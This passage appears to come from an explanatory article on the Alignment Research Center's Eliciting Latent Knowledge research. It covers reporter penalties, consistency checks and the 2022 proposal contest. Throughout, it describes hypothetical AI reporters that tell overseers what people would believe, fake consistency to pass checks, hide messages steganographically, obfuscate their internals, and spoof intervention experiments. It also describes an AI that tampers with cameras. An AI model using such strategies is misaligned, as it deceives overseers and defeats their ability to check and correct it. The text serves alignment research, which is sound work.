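The same example shows how a penalty on computation can favor the human simulator over the translator. To find an object in one of the predictor's histories, the translator must compare every cell of the pattern. The human simulator works with counts, and ARC assumed that people who live among larger objects also make coarser observations. Under that assumption, the time needed to check an explanation against the counts grows more slowly than the number of cells.

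### Computation time

A time penalty seems promising because the human simulator must reason through the human model to answer even one simple question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. In ARC's sample code, the penalty is the time the reporter takes to answer. A practical version would calculate that time from the architecture and the input so that gradient descent could use it. It would also need a reporter whose weights control how long it computes.

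The translator also takes longer to look things up in a bigger predictor. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question. This would be a complete counterexample if the human simulator always took the same time. But the human simulator may take longer too, because inferring the causes of what a video shows can be extremely hard, and the simulator's answers improve the longer it searches. The predictor already does this kind of search to make its forecast, and the translator can reuse the results. As predictors grow and solve harder problems, the time this saves the translator may grow too.

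Suppose the human simulator spends 1,000 steps checking each of the hundred possible camera vulnerabilities from the previous section, or 100,000 steps in all. The predictor has already identified the vulnerability that the plan exploits, and the translator needs 20,000 steps to find and translate that conclusion, so the translator is five times as fast. But if only five of the vulnerabilities ever appear in the training data, the human simulator can check just those five in 5,000 steps, which makes it four times as fast as the translator.

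In the counterexample from Christiano and colleagues, the inference problems in training are easy enough that the time the human simulator needs stops growing, so with a sufficiently large predictor, translation takes longer than simulating the human. Some problems, such as encrypted messages, will always be too hard for the human simulator, but they don't help the translator, because the predictor may be unable to solve them either. The overseer needs questions whose answers the predictor has already computed to make its predictions, but which would take a long time to answer by human reasoning from the video. Someone must also know the right answers in order to label them.

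Even with such questions, translation would have to save the most time, and some other shortcut might speed up the human simulator more. Christiano and colleagues still wrote that, compared with the earlier counterexamples, "this one offers much more hope", because they could not rule out a clever set of training questions that would give the translator a large enough advantage. They left the idea open for further research, and thought that checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across cases might strengthen it.

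### Reading early computation

The human simulator reads the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator reads earlier variables. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalising a reporter for relying on the late variables, which they call "downstream". The reporter would choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and the penalty would count all the computation needed to produce them. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring those attached to earlier layers.

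On its own, the penalty would not apply to a reporter that read only the predictor's inputs and repeated the whole calculation itself. The penalty therefore has to include the reporter's own computation. ARC's sample code does this by giving the reporter only the first part of the video, the actions, and the random numbers the predictor used to pick out one scene. The reporter can recompute whatever it needs from these, but later variables take more time because it must first compute everything that leads up to them.

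Suppose the predictor works through events in the order they happen. A robber covers the camera with a picture of the diamond and steals the real one at minute 10. At minute 30, the picture tears and reveals the theft. A direct translator can answer "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?" once the calculation reaches minute 10. The human simulator has to continue to the end of the video, because a clue that changes a viewer's mind could appear at any time. The translator therefore gets the smaller penalty.

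In the counterexample, when each further variable takes a lot of computation, a fast reporter can save time by looking for an argument that already settles the question, instead of following events in order until it reaches the answer. A quick, rough simulation might provide such an argument. The overseer wants the reporter to stop when it finds an argument that the diamond really is in the room. But a reporter can often stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will believe the diamond is in the room. This shortcut still gives correct answers in training, because people are right about the training cases, so the penalty favours it if it ever saves time there.

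A more careful robber might tamper with the camera at minute 5 so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, then take the diamond at minute 10 only if the theft is certain to go unnoticed. The tampering settles what people will believe five minutes before the diamond's fate is decided. The reporter with the shortcut stops at minute 5 and answers that the diamond is safe. The vault's own AI could do the same as the robber. A search for plans that make this reporter answer "yes" could select this kind of tampering.

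Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest proposed other limits on which activations a reporter may read. In March 2022, the center's *ELK prize results* described almost the same counterexample for every version in which the reporter chooses its activations case by case. The counterexample is that determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

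ARC still saw some progress in this failure. The reporter with the shortcut uses evidence that the diamond is really there, as well as evidence about what people will believe, so it must be able to translate to some extent. If the overseer knew all such shortcuts in advance, they could train a translator to do well in combination with the shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts. Since nobody would know them in advance, ARC considered using imitative generalisation, which searches for knowledge that people could use to make better predictions. People with AI help would try to do as well as possible under the penalty, using whatever translations and shortcuts the search found. Later the overseer would ask the same people for their honest answers instead. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force a typical bad reporter to rely on translation in this way.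 Presenting the shortcuts in a form that people can use might also take more resources than training a reporter to use them directly.

### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

The comparison so far assumes that the human simulator must supply its own model of human reasoning. But a predictor that forecasts what people do must already contain such a model, and the human simulator might reuse it. In the invented Game of Life numbers, if 1,000 bits were enough to locate the 60,000-bit theory inside the predictor, the two reporters would be equally complex when the patterns have about 167 cells, instead of 10,000. Christiano and colleagues thought this kind of weight-sharing was almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter were trained together. Christiano had it in mind when he first wrote about the problem.

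Most of ARC's counterexamples nevertheless leave out weight-sharing, and ARC argued that the case without it is harder. A method might stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people, but the reporter could still learn its own model of them, and this could still be simpler than translation. A method that defeats this self-contained human simulator has to exploit something other than simplicity, and in most other respects the simulator behaves like the weight-sharing version. The self-contained version also requires fewer assumptions, since it works even if the predictor contains no knowledge of people.

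This is a good reason to choose the self-contained version when looking for a method that never fails, but weight-sharing could still matter in practice. Under a time penalty, a reporter saves no time by borrowing the predictor's model of people if it still has to run that model. But if the forecast includes a person in the vault who wonders whether the diamond is real, the predictor may already have computed that person's conclusion, and copying it could be faster than translating.

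Weight-sharing might also help the builder, though ARC doubted that it would solve anything. ARC's counterexample to a different penalty, one that favours reporters closely tied to a particular predictor, needs a very simple predictor, and a predictor that must represent people and their senses can't be extremely simple. But knowing how people answer questions reveals as much about the human part of the predictor as a translation does, so the translator would have to gain its advantage from the rest of the predictor.

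### What gradient descent already favours

Gradient descent already tends to find some kinds of reporter rather than others, a tendency researchers call its inductive bias, and any penalty adds to it. If this bias strongly favoured translation, a small penalty might be enough. Christiano and colleagues wrote only that it was "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) is more doubtful about the time penalty than ARC was. A prior here is a ranking used to choose between models that fit the data equally well, and a speed prior ranks fast models highly. Hubinger's main objection is that favouring speed is not enough, because the fastest way to answer the training questions may be a lookup table that stores every answer and is useless for any new question. To exclude such tables, the prior must also favour simplicity, which brings back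 the problem that the translator may be far more complex than the human simulator.

The translator must then save enough time to justify its extra complexity. If it saves 80,000 steps per question but needs 6 million more bits, it is preferred only if the penalty for one step is more than 75 times the penalty for one bit. A worst-case breaker can always add more bits to the translation, and raising the time penalty to compensate favors lookup tables. Hubinger reported that many additions to a simplicity prior help the translator more than the human simulator, but that none he had found worked without the simplicity term.

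A commenter pointed out that lookup tables are not always fastest. If speed means circuit depth, the longest chain of logic gates from input to output, a table with n entries needs a depth of roughly log n. A circuit that only reads the last bit of its input needs a fixed depth, however large the equivalent table would be. A preference for speed would therefore favor very shallow computations over lookup tables, but there is little reason to think that translation is that shallow.

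Hubinger also worried that fast models would generalise badly. For example, a model might be trained on spheres that bounce around in a box and mostly collide with their neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster one checks only neighbouring pairs, and fails once the spheres mix. More varied training data would correct this, but a reporter's training data cannot include the most important cases, those that fool people. Another worry was that a reporter might run its own internal search for a way to answer. The quickest search tends to find methods that are easy to specify, so a penalty on time could end up selecting for simplicity.

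Hubinger did not reject speed priors altogether. Counting the gates in a circuit avoids having to balance speed against simplicity, because each gate adds to both the circuit's work and the length of its description. He knew of no reason why the balance this sets should favour the translator, and no strong reason why it should not. He thought a preference for speed would probably make AI safer on the whole, though it might reduce performance. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review from December 2022, covered his arguments on both sides and then turned to maze games as toy tasks for studying deceptive models.

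Another objection is that neither program length nor running time describes what gradient descent does. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that the prior that matters most is how likely a network with random weights is to compute a given function. In the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks, for example, training barely changes the features a network starts with, so a short or fast circuit has almost no influence unless it was likely to be there at the start. This limit is only a rough guide to networks of practical size, which do learn new features. Carlsmith, examining arguments that training might produce scheming AI, made the related complaint that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how gradient descent selects for it.

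These objections weaken predictions in both directions. The crossover at 10,000 cells comes from comparing the lengths of two descriptions, and gradient descent might find the longer one more easily. The objections also make weight-sharing more important than it is in ARC's worst-case argument. If training tends to find whatever is easy to reach from its starting point, a reporter that begins with the predictor's weights may be able to reuse a model of human beliefs already in them. It may also be able to reuse the predictor's variables for the diamond, and general arguments about simplicity or speed can't determine which of the two it will use.

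Christiano and colleagues wrote that if they suddenly had to make a powerful AI safe, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties, including several balances between speed and complexity, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. They reasoned that a reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is most likely to fail by repeating what people would believe. An alarming answer that no human observer would have given therefore deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. The rule would stop working if training rewarded any reporter for alarming answers or for disagreeing with the others.

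## Checking that a reporter fits its model and tells a consistent story

Penalising large or slow reporters can favour the human simulator once translation becomes long or slow enough. Christiano and colleagues also proposed testing how closely a reporter depends on the particular predictor it reads, and whether its answers across many situations could all describe the same world.

### A dictionary that fits one predictor

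A direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To answer whether the diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If another predictor uses those variables for something else, the same test gives meaningless answers. The human simulator needs only the variables that hold the video and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalizing reporters that work well with many predictors. This specificity penalty is roughly the logarithm of the number of those predictors, and it would be used alongside a penalty on complexity or computation time.

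The logarithm turns this number into bits. Suppose a predictor takes N bits to describe, so there are 2ᴺ possible predictors, and fitting a given reporter fixes s of those bits. Then about 2ᴺ⁻ˢ predictors remain, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is N − s.

The translator can make up for its length under this penalty because its definitions also carry information about the predictor. If the test on variables 38 and 187 detects a diamond in the room, and people know that diamonds usually stay where they are, then the predictor must have rules that usually keep those two variables equal. Someone who already had the translator and the human model could therefore describe the predictor in fewer bits. If the saving is large enough, the predictor and the translator together take fewer bits than the predictor and the human simulator.

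Suppose, as an invented example, that the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits, the translator 200,000 and the human simulator 60,000. The human simulator is 140,000 bits smaller than the translator, so a penalty on size alone would favour it. Now suppose that fitting the translator determines 190,000 bits of the predictor, while fitting the human simulator determines almost none. Adding the specificity penalty to each reporter's size gives 200,000 + 810,000 = 1,010,000 bits for the translator and about 60,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,060,000 bits for the human simulator, so training favours the translator.

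### Searching for alternative predictors

Nobody can count all the predictors that suit a reporter. Christiano and colleagues estimate the number from how easy it is to find a simpler one, using a score L for each predictor:

L = inconsistency with the reporter + size of the predictor

To measure inconsistency, the predictor generates a video from some starting footage and actions. A person asks a question about the video, the reporter answers from the predictor's internal state, and the person grades the answer. Gradient descent then starts from the real predictor's weights and lowers L, which removes whatever the predictor doesn't need in order to fit the reporter. The result is an alternative predictor. The full penalty, which includes the reporter's own size, is:

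Penalty = L(real predictor) − L(alternative predictor) + size of the reporter

With the human simulator, the search can remove most of the predictor's model of the world as long as the videos and answers still look sensible, so the two scores differ widely. With the translator, the search has to keep the variables and relationships that the translator uses. In the invented example, the alternative predictor that fits the translator takes about 190,000 bits, which gives the same difference of 810,000.

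A new search at every training step would be slow, so the overseer would run one search alongside ordinary training and keep updating the same alternative predictor. The simplest predictor that fits a reporter may be one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen, so people would also have to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to be in the same place a moment later. A reporter might also lower its penalty by making simpler predictors hard to find, even if many exist. Christiano and colleagues thought a working version would have to measure how much the reporter helps to compress each step of the predictor's training. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano on an earlier algorithm with a similar structure, had already identified many problems with that algorithm and ways to fix some of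 them.

### A reporter that checks its predictor first

In the counterexample, a human simulator stores a description of one particular predictor. Before answering each question, it compares a randomly chosen part of the actual predictor with this description. If they match, it answers as a person would. Otherwise it answers nonsensically, so it works with only that predictor. The spot checks take little time, and a few of them can make this reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than the translator is.

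The stored description adds to the reporter's size, which matters when the predictor is complicated. In the example above, the reporter grows to 1,060,000 bits while its specificity penalty falls to zero. The total is still 1,060,000 bits, so the translator still scores better.

But a predictor can have a short description and still contain an enormous number of variables. A simulation of physics might have variables for every atom and apply the same few laws to all of them. Suppose that such a predictor takes only 50,000 bits, that the reporters have the same sizes as before, and that fitting the translator fixes every bit of the predictor:

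| Reporter | Size of reporter | Specificity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Human simulator | 60,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| Human simulator that checks first | 110,000 | 0 | 110,000 |

The translator is 140,000 bits longer than the human simulator, and a 50,000-bit predictor can't make up the difference. Giving specificity more weight doesn't help. If it counted three times as much, the ordinary human simulator's total would rise to 210,000, which is worse than the translator's, but the total for the simulator that checks first would stay at 110,000. With any more weight on specificity than on complexity, a reporter gains by memorising its predictor, which is presumably why Christiano and colleagues require the two to have equal weight.

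Two entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalising even a reporter that works with only one predictor, if a simple change would make it work with many. In an ordinary program, deleting the check that restricts it to one predictor is a simple change. The center answered that training could find an obfuscated program, which still runs but which nobody can easily adapt. Such a program could still be simpler than the translator, and adapting it could be as hard as learning a new human simulator from scratch.

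Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about shortening the translator. It might contain only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle. A search would look for something in the predictor that fits these facts, and everything else people know about diamonds would help confirm the result. This could work best when the predictor is simple, the case where the specificity penalty fails. However, "whatever people would take for a diamond" fits the same facts. The method needs a short description of the permitted definitions that excludes this one, and it isn't clear that one exists.

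### Comparing answers across situations

The human simulator treats each video separately and gives whatever answer a person would find most convincing, so its answers need not be consistent with each other. Suppose two plans involve almost the same actions and lead to almost the same video, but one video has a brief flicker that reveals somebody has tampered with the camera. If the reporter mentions tampering only when there is a flicker, it may be describing what people can detect instead of what happened.

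Christiano had already tried to turn this intuition into a training rule in an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The difficulty was defining a small change in the AI's own picture of the world without using the human simulator to interpret that picture. The post also mentioned the possibility of requiring certain facts to be independent of each other. The human simulator might break such a rule because it spreads its probability over every world that could have produced the video.

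Christiano and colleagues later worked out an example of this. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. In some range of situations, the vault stops the robber 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors to make it look as if nothing happened. Some of the vault's plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor represents this mechanism and gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present. People can notice X but don't understand what it does, so their model still gives tampering a 1% chance.

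Suppose that in both models tampering and a successful defence are independent, a successful defence has a 1% chance, and the diamond looks safe if either happens. When X is present, the probability of a safe-looking diamond is then 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.51% in the predictor, but only 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% in the human model.

In the other half of the cases the diamond is visibly gone, and the human simulator answers that there was neither tampering nor a successful defence. When the diamond looks safe, a person has two equally likely explanations and little reason to believe both. The human model gives each a probability of 0.01 ÷ 0.0199, or about 50%, and both together 0.0001 ÷ 0.0199, or about 0.5%. Multiplying by 0.4951, the share of cases in which the diamond looks safe, gives the human simulator's overall figures:

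| When X is present | Christiano and colleagues | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator: tampering | 25% | 24.88% |
| Human simulator: diamond safe | 25% | 24.88% |
| Human simulator: both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if those two were independent | 6% | 6.19% |
| Direct translator: tampering | 49% | 49% |
| Direct translator: diamond safe | 1% | 1% |
| Direct translator: both | 0.5% | 0.49% |

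Most of the differences are due to rounding, but the human simulator's figure for both events should be about half the published 0.5%, which is right only for the cases in which the diamond looks safe. The correction makes the pattern slightly stronger. The human simulator reports both events about one twenty-fifth as often as it would if they were independent, while the direct translator's answers show no correlation.

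The correlation arises because people underestimate how often X leads to a safe-looking video. If the predictor also gave such a video a 1.99% chance, the human simulator would report each event 1% of the time and both 0.01% of the time, as expected if the two were independent. If people overestimated the chance, the correlation would be positive. In a real vault, tampering and defence might not be independent, for instance because the vault has resources for only one of them. The human simulator's reports of them would still be more negatively correlated than the direct translator's whenever people underestimate the chance of a safe-looking video.

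To use this as a penalty, the overseer asks the reporter about many situations: whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The overseer can tell from the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations of answers which way people's expectations are wrong, and so which correlation to penalise. Someone still has to identify X as a property worth asking about, which could take a lot of work.

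### Two provers who cannot communicate

If the overseer compares randomly chosen groups of situations, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent without knowing which other situations are in the group. There are exponentially many possible groups. Christiano and colleagues hoped that at some point answering honestly would take less computation than keeping a false story consistent.

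They compared this with a result from computational complexity theory, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a far more powerful prover that tries to convince it of a claim. A single prover can compute the most convincing reply to each question using polynomial space, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The verifier therefore can't use a single prover to confirm claims that are too hard to check in polynomial space.

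The verifier can compare the replies of two provers who cannot communicate. Neither prover knows what the verifier asked the other, so a false story has to stay consistent across every combination of questions they might get. In general, they can't construct such a story even in exponential time, so answering honestly is their best strategy for a much broader class of problems. The verifier can also check far more with two such cooperating provers than with two competing ones, who resemble the opponents in a debate.

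In ELK, one reporter answering about two different inputs takes the place of the two provers. By analogy, comparing the reporter's answers could reveal much more than judging each answer separately. But the mathematical result relies on questions designed to expose a false story with high probability. Nobody has designed such questions about diamonds and cameras, and the people who compare the answers have mistaken beliefs of their own.

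### A reporter that learns to look consistent

The obvious counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers pass the checks. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* had described a general version, which gives the answers with the highest expected reward, however the overseer defines the reward. No other reporter can score higher, and Christiano thought it would be about as simple as the human simulator, though perhaps slightly slower. For the correlation check, Christiano and colleagues sketched how such a reporter might work:

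1. It starts with the human simulator's answers.
2. It looks for properties X, Y and Z such that X holds in the current situation and the human simulator would make Y and Z correlated given X.
3. It works out which way people's expectations are wrong, and so which correlation the overseer will penalise.
4. It changes its answers about Y and Z to push the correlation in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the forecast video.
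5. It repeats this for enough properties that the lower consistency penalty outweighs the cost of departing from human answers.

In the vault example, such answers could report tampering in 28.9% of cases where X is present, a safe diamond in 28.9%, and both in 8.4%. The two events are then independent, and the diamond looks safe in 49.5% of cases, which agrees with the predictor. The answers pass the correlation check, but they treat the diamond as safe almost 29 times as often as the predictor does. The reporter could even create a positive correlation, which might score better than honesty. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether that would defeat consistency checks.

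Most of this work depends on the size of the human model, which stays the same as the predictor grows. The exception is step 3, which seems to require running the predictor on several situations that involve X. But an intermediate model, only slightly better than the human one, might be enough to reveal many of people's mistakes. If the human model has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, the reporter could run the intermediate model 500 billion times with the compute needed to run the predictor once. For a predictor that large, faking consistency could take much less compute than translating.

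This counterexample is weaker than the one about checking the predictor first. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People usually need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as the assumption that simple models that have worked before will keep working. They also expected that in some possible worlds a reporter could find the cheating strategy quickly. But they called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might well give translation a large computational advantage. The five steps are also only a sketch. To confirm that the strategy works, someone would have to specify the checks and the reporter exactly and show that the loss is low.

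The impossibility result from Friedl and colleagues depends on two goals that require the same answers throughout training. A check that catches the ordinary human simulator separates one such pair of goals, but "answer truthfully" and "pass every check" can still lead to the same behaviour in training. However, the result assumes that all agents make the best possible use of their world models, and does not account for differences in computing power. Consistency checks rely on the hope that passing them dishonestly would take too much computation, and the result does not rule this out.

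### Training many reporters and heeding any alarm

Even unreliable penalties are useful in the emergency strategy of Christiano and colleagues, which is to train many reporters and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. The overseer doesn't need to know which penalty favours translation, as long as at least one reporter reports the tampering. Some reporters would be trained with a penalty for reading late variables, and others with a penalty that combines specificity, complexity and speed. The overseer would add the strongest available consistency checks and look for questions that are easy for anyone who knows what happened but slow to answer by guesswork. Christiano and colleagues had no recipe for finding such checks or questions, so the strategy relies on highly skilled people to come up with them.

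The reporters would also differ in architecture, training algorithm and data. Some would learn from labels that people had checked very carefully, and others from harder cases, where mistakes are more likely. Where possible, the overseer would keep some of this data out of the predictor's training, so that the predictor could not reliably predict what human evaluators can detect. With more time, Christiano and colleagues would also have tested the methods by training reporters on weaker labels and having better-informed people judge the answers. Without a varied group of reporters, they would probably have recommended much more caution.

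Reporters should not be required to agree with one another. Some contest entrants proposed selecting reporters whose answers matched the others', and the Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if the group already contains direct translators. If training favours human simulators, a rule that rewards agreement may favour them too. For example, in a group of 19 human simulators and one direct translator, a majority vote would overrule the only reporter that detected the theft.

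Heeding every alarm also means rejecting safe plans. If each of 20 reporters wrongly reports tampering in 5% of safe plans, and their errors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm in about 64% of safe plans. This is acceptable if the SmartVault's search finds plenty of good plans. A greater danger is that every reporter is a human simulator, in which case none will report tampering that people can't detect. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach could plausibly work in practice for ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to learn or plan internally.

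## The 2022 contest for new proposals

By the start of 2022, ARC had a counterexample to every training method it had thought of, so it asked the public for more. It offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and took entries until 15 February. An entry that survived every counterexample ARC had already described would win $5,000, even if it did not solve ELK. The top prize was for a promising idea that ARC had not considered or that took a new idea to break.

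The announcement listed nine features that a test case might have. Six restate the difficulties that had defeated ARC's own penalties, such as a predictor that is enormous but has a very short description. The other three concern tampering:

- The predictor may foresee tampering that leaves nothing for a person to notice.
- After the tampering, no further action may reveal it, because the camera and actuators may now be connected to a convincing simulation instead of the vault.
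- Undetectable tampering may have nothing in common, as far as people can see, with the detectable kind.

These rule out two hopes that the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had identified in other researchers' earlier suggestions. One was that extra sensors or experiments would expose the tampering, and the other was that covert tampering would resemble visible tampering. ARC paid $11,000 in retroactive prizes for proposals by David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit. It also warned entrants that the breaker would often reply with a reporter that chooses its answers to minimise the proposed loss.

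According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), 25 people sent in 30 proposals by mid-January, and eight of them shared $70,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won $50,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC had counterexamples to all the main families of approaches.

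### What a solution could cost

One person suggested training the predictor to use human concepts. An extra term in the loss would reward a model in which people doing "digital neuroscience" could easily find neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors. ARC replied that people might not be able to understand the best predictor at all. A developer who insisted on human concepts could end up with a worse predictor and lose to a developer who did not. Entrants therefore had to leave the predictor's training mostly unchanged and work on the reporter instead.

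Penalties on the reporter also increase the compute needed for training, because they steer it away from a fast, simple human simulator. But ARC hoped that training the reporter would take perhaps 10% as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's compute would then raise the total by only about 9%, from 110 to 120 units if the predictor takes 100. Forcing the predictor itself to use less efficient concepts could increase the total far more.

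ARC also objected that a model rewarded for having interesting neurons may develop neurons that look interesting but play no part in its predictions. ARC saw only one way to answer this objection, which was to show that for any alien model there is a comprehensible one of similar complexity that behaves the same way.

ARC also guessed that a method that solved ELK for AI of any ability, but required far too many resources, would be most of the way to a full solution.

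### Reporters that are useful to another system

Several entrants noted that a human simulator uses little of the information in the predictor. They proposed training that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

A reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, uses the random numbers to pick one, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but give no new information about the diamond.

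The largest group of prizewinners tried to reward useful variation instead. They added an auxiliary model that uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, and they rewarded the reporter if its answers helped. In the most common version, the auxiliary model guesses the predictor's activations. In others, it forecasts later observations, tampers with sensors, or defends them against tampering. Random answers should be of little use, especially if the auxiliary model has too little computing power to work back from them to the activations.

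The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first counterexample was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent text. The reporter could pass on information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people cannot settle. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions, all independent, and the true answer to each is "no" 95% of the time. Honest answers carry about 5.7 bits in total. A reporter that uses "yes" and "no" as an arbitrary code can send 20 bits, so it is more useful to the auxiliary model than an honest one. ARC thought that channels like these are almost always available, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that this counterexample defeated.

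The better entries closed these channels by allowing only a few possible answers, or by requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then needs a reporter that hides its message in which complete, consistent world it describes. For example, events on the dark side of the moon have no bearing on the vault, so the reporter can describe them in whatever way suits the message. The overseer could leave out irrelevant questions like these, but not questions about tampering. Where tampering is plausible, the video leaves many facts open, including whether any tampering took place, and the reporter can hide its message in its answers about those facts. ARC admitted that this encoding might take too much computation in general. ARC had to assume a world in which the encoding was feasible, and counted this as a substantial new assumption, so these entries won prizes.

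One prizewinner objected that ARC had misjudged another of their proposals, which worked in the opposite direction. A model learns to generate the predictor's activations, z, from a question Q and an answer A. To answer a new question, the overseer applies Bayes' rule:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

If "yes" and "no" are initially equally likely, and the activations are 50 times as probable given "no", the answer is "no" with a probability of 50/51, or about 98%. The entrant argued that hidden codes would not help here, because the generator has the lowest loss when it matches the true distribution of activations. ARC agreed that this seemed more promising than the versions that steganography defeats. It suspected that the counterexample to penalising late variables would also apply, but had only a sketch of how. It also worried that a single answer provides so little information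 about a huge set of activations that the model might barely use it.

Making the reporter useful to people instead of to another AI works worse. People predict best when their picture of the world fits what they are about to see. A human simulator with access to the whole forecast video can describe a world that people would expect to produce exactly that video, while a true description could lead them to expect something else.

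Another proposal tried to make the predictor depend on honest reporting. Partway through the predictor's calculation, the reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, a separate AI reasons about that description using the human model, and the predictor uses the result. A human simulator would save the predictor no work, because the simulator would already have done all the human reasoning. But the predictor could also describe a fictional room where a computer in the corner runs a calculation the predictor needs and everything that happens next depends on the output. The separate AI would then do that calculation. This could be a more efficient use of the separate AI than giving it a true description.

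### Interventions on the predictor

Abram Demski's winning proposal used internal access more directly, by altering the predictor's activations and seeing what followed. In outline:

1. A person questions the reporter about some situation.
2. The person, or a random procedure, picks a different answer to one question, such as "no" to "Is the camera working?"
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give this answer.
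4. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
5. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

With a direct translator, the change should alter whatever represents the camera, and the predictor should then compute the consequences using its own rules. The human simulator takes its answers from the forecast video, which the predictor produces last, so little is left to recompute.

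This is easiest if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but ARC did not think one could assume that. A predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language, and where it stores a given fact might depend on which other facts it detected first. The same problem ruled out entries that let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question.

If the locations are not fixed, ARC's counterexample is a reporter that fakes the whole experiment. This reporter monitors one part of the predictor's calculation, which ARC called the "signal". As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as an ordinary human simulator. If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the camera is broken", and gives the answers a person would give under that supposition.

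The search in step 3 finds this change because it looks for the smallest one. Picking out one of 1,000 suppositions takes only 10 bits, so changing ten binary variables in the signal could be enough, while a real change to how the predictor represents the camera might involve thousands. The resulting answers are very plausible because they come from a simulated person. The overseer therefore sees sensible results, even though the change did not alter any part of the predictor that represents the camera.

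### The obfuscated human simulator

A human simulator has to contain a model of a person, so entrants suggested looking for that model directly and penalising the reporter during training for signs of it. A second AI could try to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. A search could measure how much the reporter would have to change before it predicted people well. Or the overseer could look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people. Since a good reporter also gives the answers people would give to easy questions, these methods have to test for predictions of something else, such as what people say when they are unsure.

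One entrant, who did not win, proposed training a human simulator on purpose and penalising the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation to the simulator or reading similar parts of the predictor. The entrant also gave a counterexample, in which the reporter could avoid the penalty by wasting some computation and reading a few parts it doesn't need.

ARC had a more general response, the obfuscated human simulator. This reporter gives the same answers as the ordinary human simulator, but its internal calculation takes a form that hides the model of a person, so nobody can easily find that model or adapt it to another task. If the human simulator is much simpler than the translator, it can be disguised and still be the simpler of the two. In the invented example, where the translator takes 200,000 bits and the human simulator takes 60,000, the disguise could add almost 140,000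 bits.

All these proposals assume that a model of a person would be easy to detect or reuse, but an obfuscated human simulator violates that assumption. It also defeats the contest's two variants of the specificity penalty, because an obfuscated reporter is no longer easy to adapt to other predictors.

As an extreme case, ARC pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. An entrant replied that this takes an absurd amount of computing resources. In a 2017 trial, a scrambled program that only checked whether 32 bits were all 1 took up 11.6 gigabytes, and researchers estimated that a scrambled version of a standard cipher would take about 272 years to run once. ARC answered that, for a given level of security, the technique should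 multiply the resources a program needs by only a constant factor. The breaker may assume an arbitrarily large gap between the human simulator and the translator, so it can always assume one that is large enough. Each of the actual proposals would also fail against much simpler disguises.

The entrant accepted this as a counterexample but still expected the overseer to win in practice. They argued that the rest of a network has to be able to use its activations, so another network should be able to learn to read them. ARC agreed that gradient descent can probably learn to use the activations of an obfuscated reporter. But these proposals also require that undoing the obfuscation be easier than turning a direct translator into a human simulator. Otherwise, a penalty for being close to a human simulator would apply just as strongly to the direct translator.

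Nobody in this exchange had measured either distance. The entrant has a good point about networks that aren't rewarded for hiding anything, but these proposals would reward the reporter for doing so. A penalty on recognisable models of people also rewards making those models unrecognisable. ARC noted that it is already hard to tell what a large network is doing from its weights, and expected that training it to be incomprehensible could quickly make this much harder.

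### Smooth changes and gradual training

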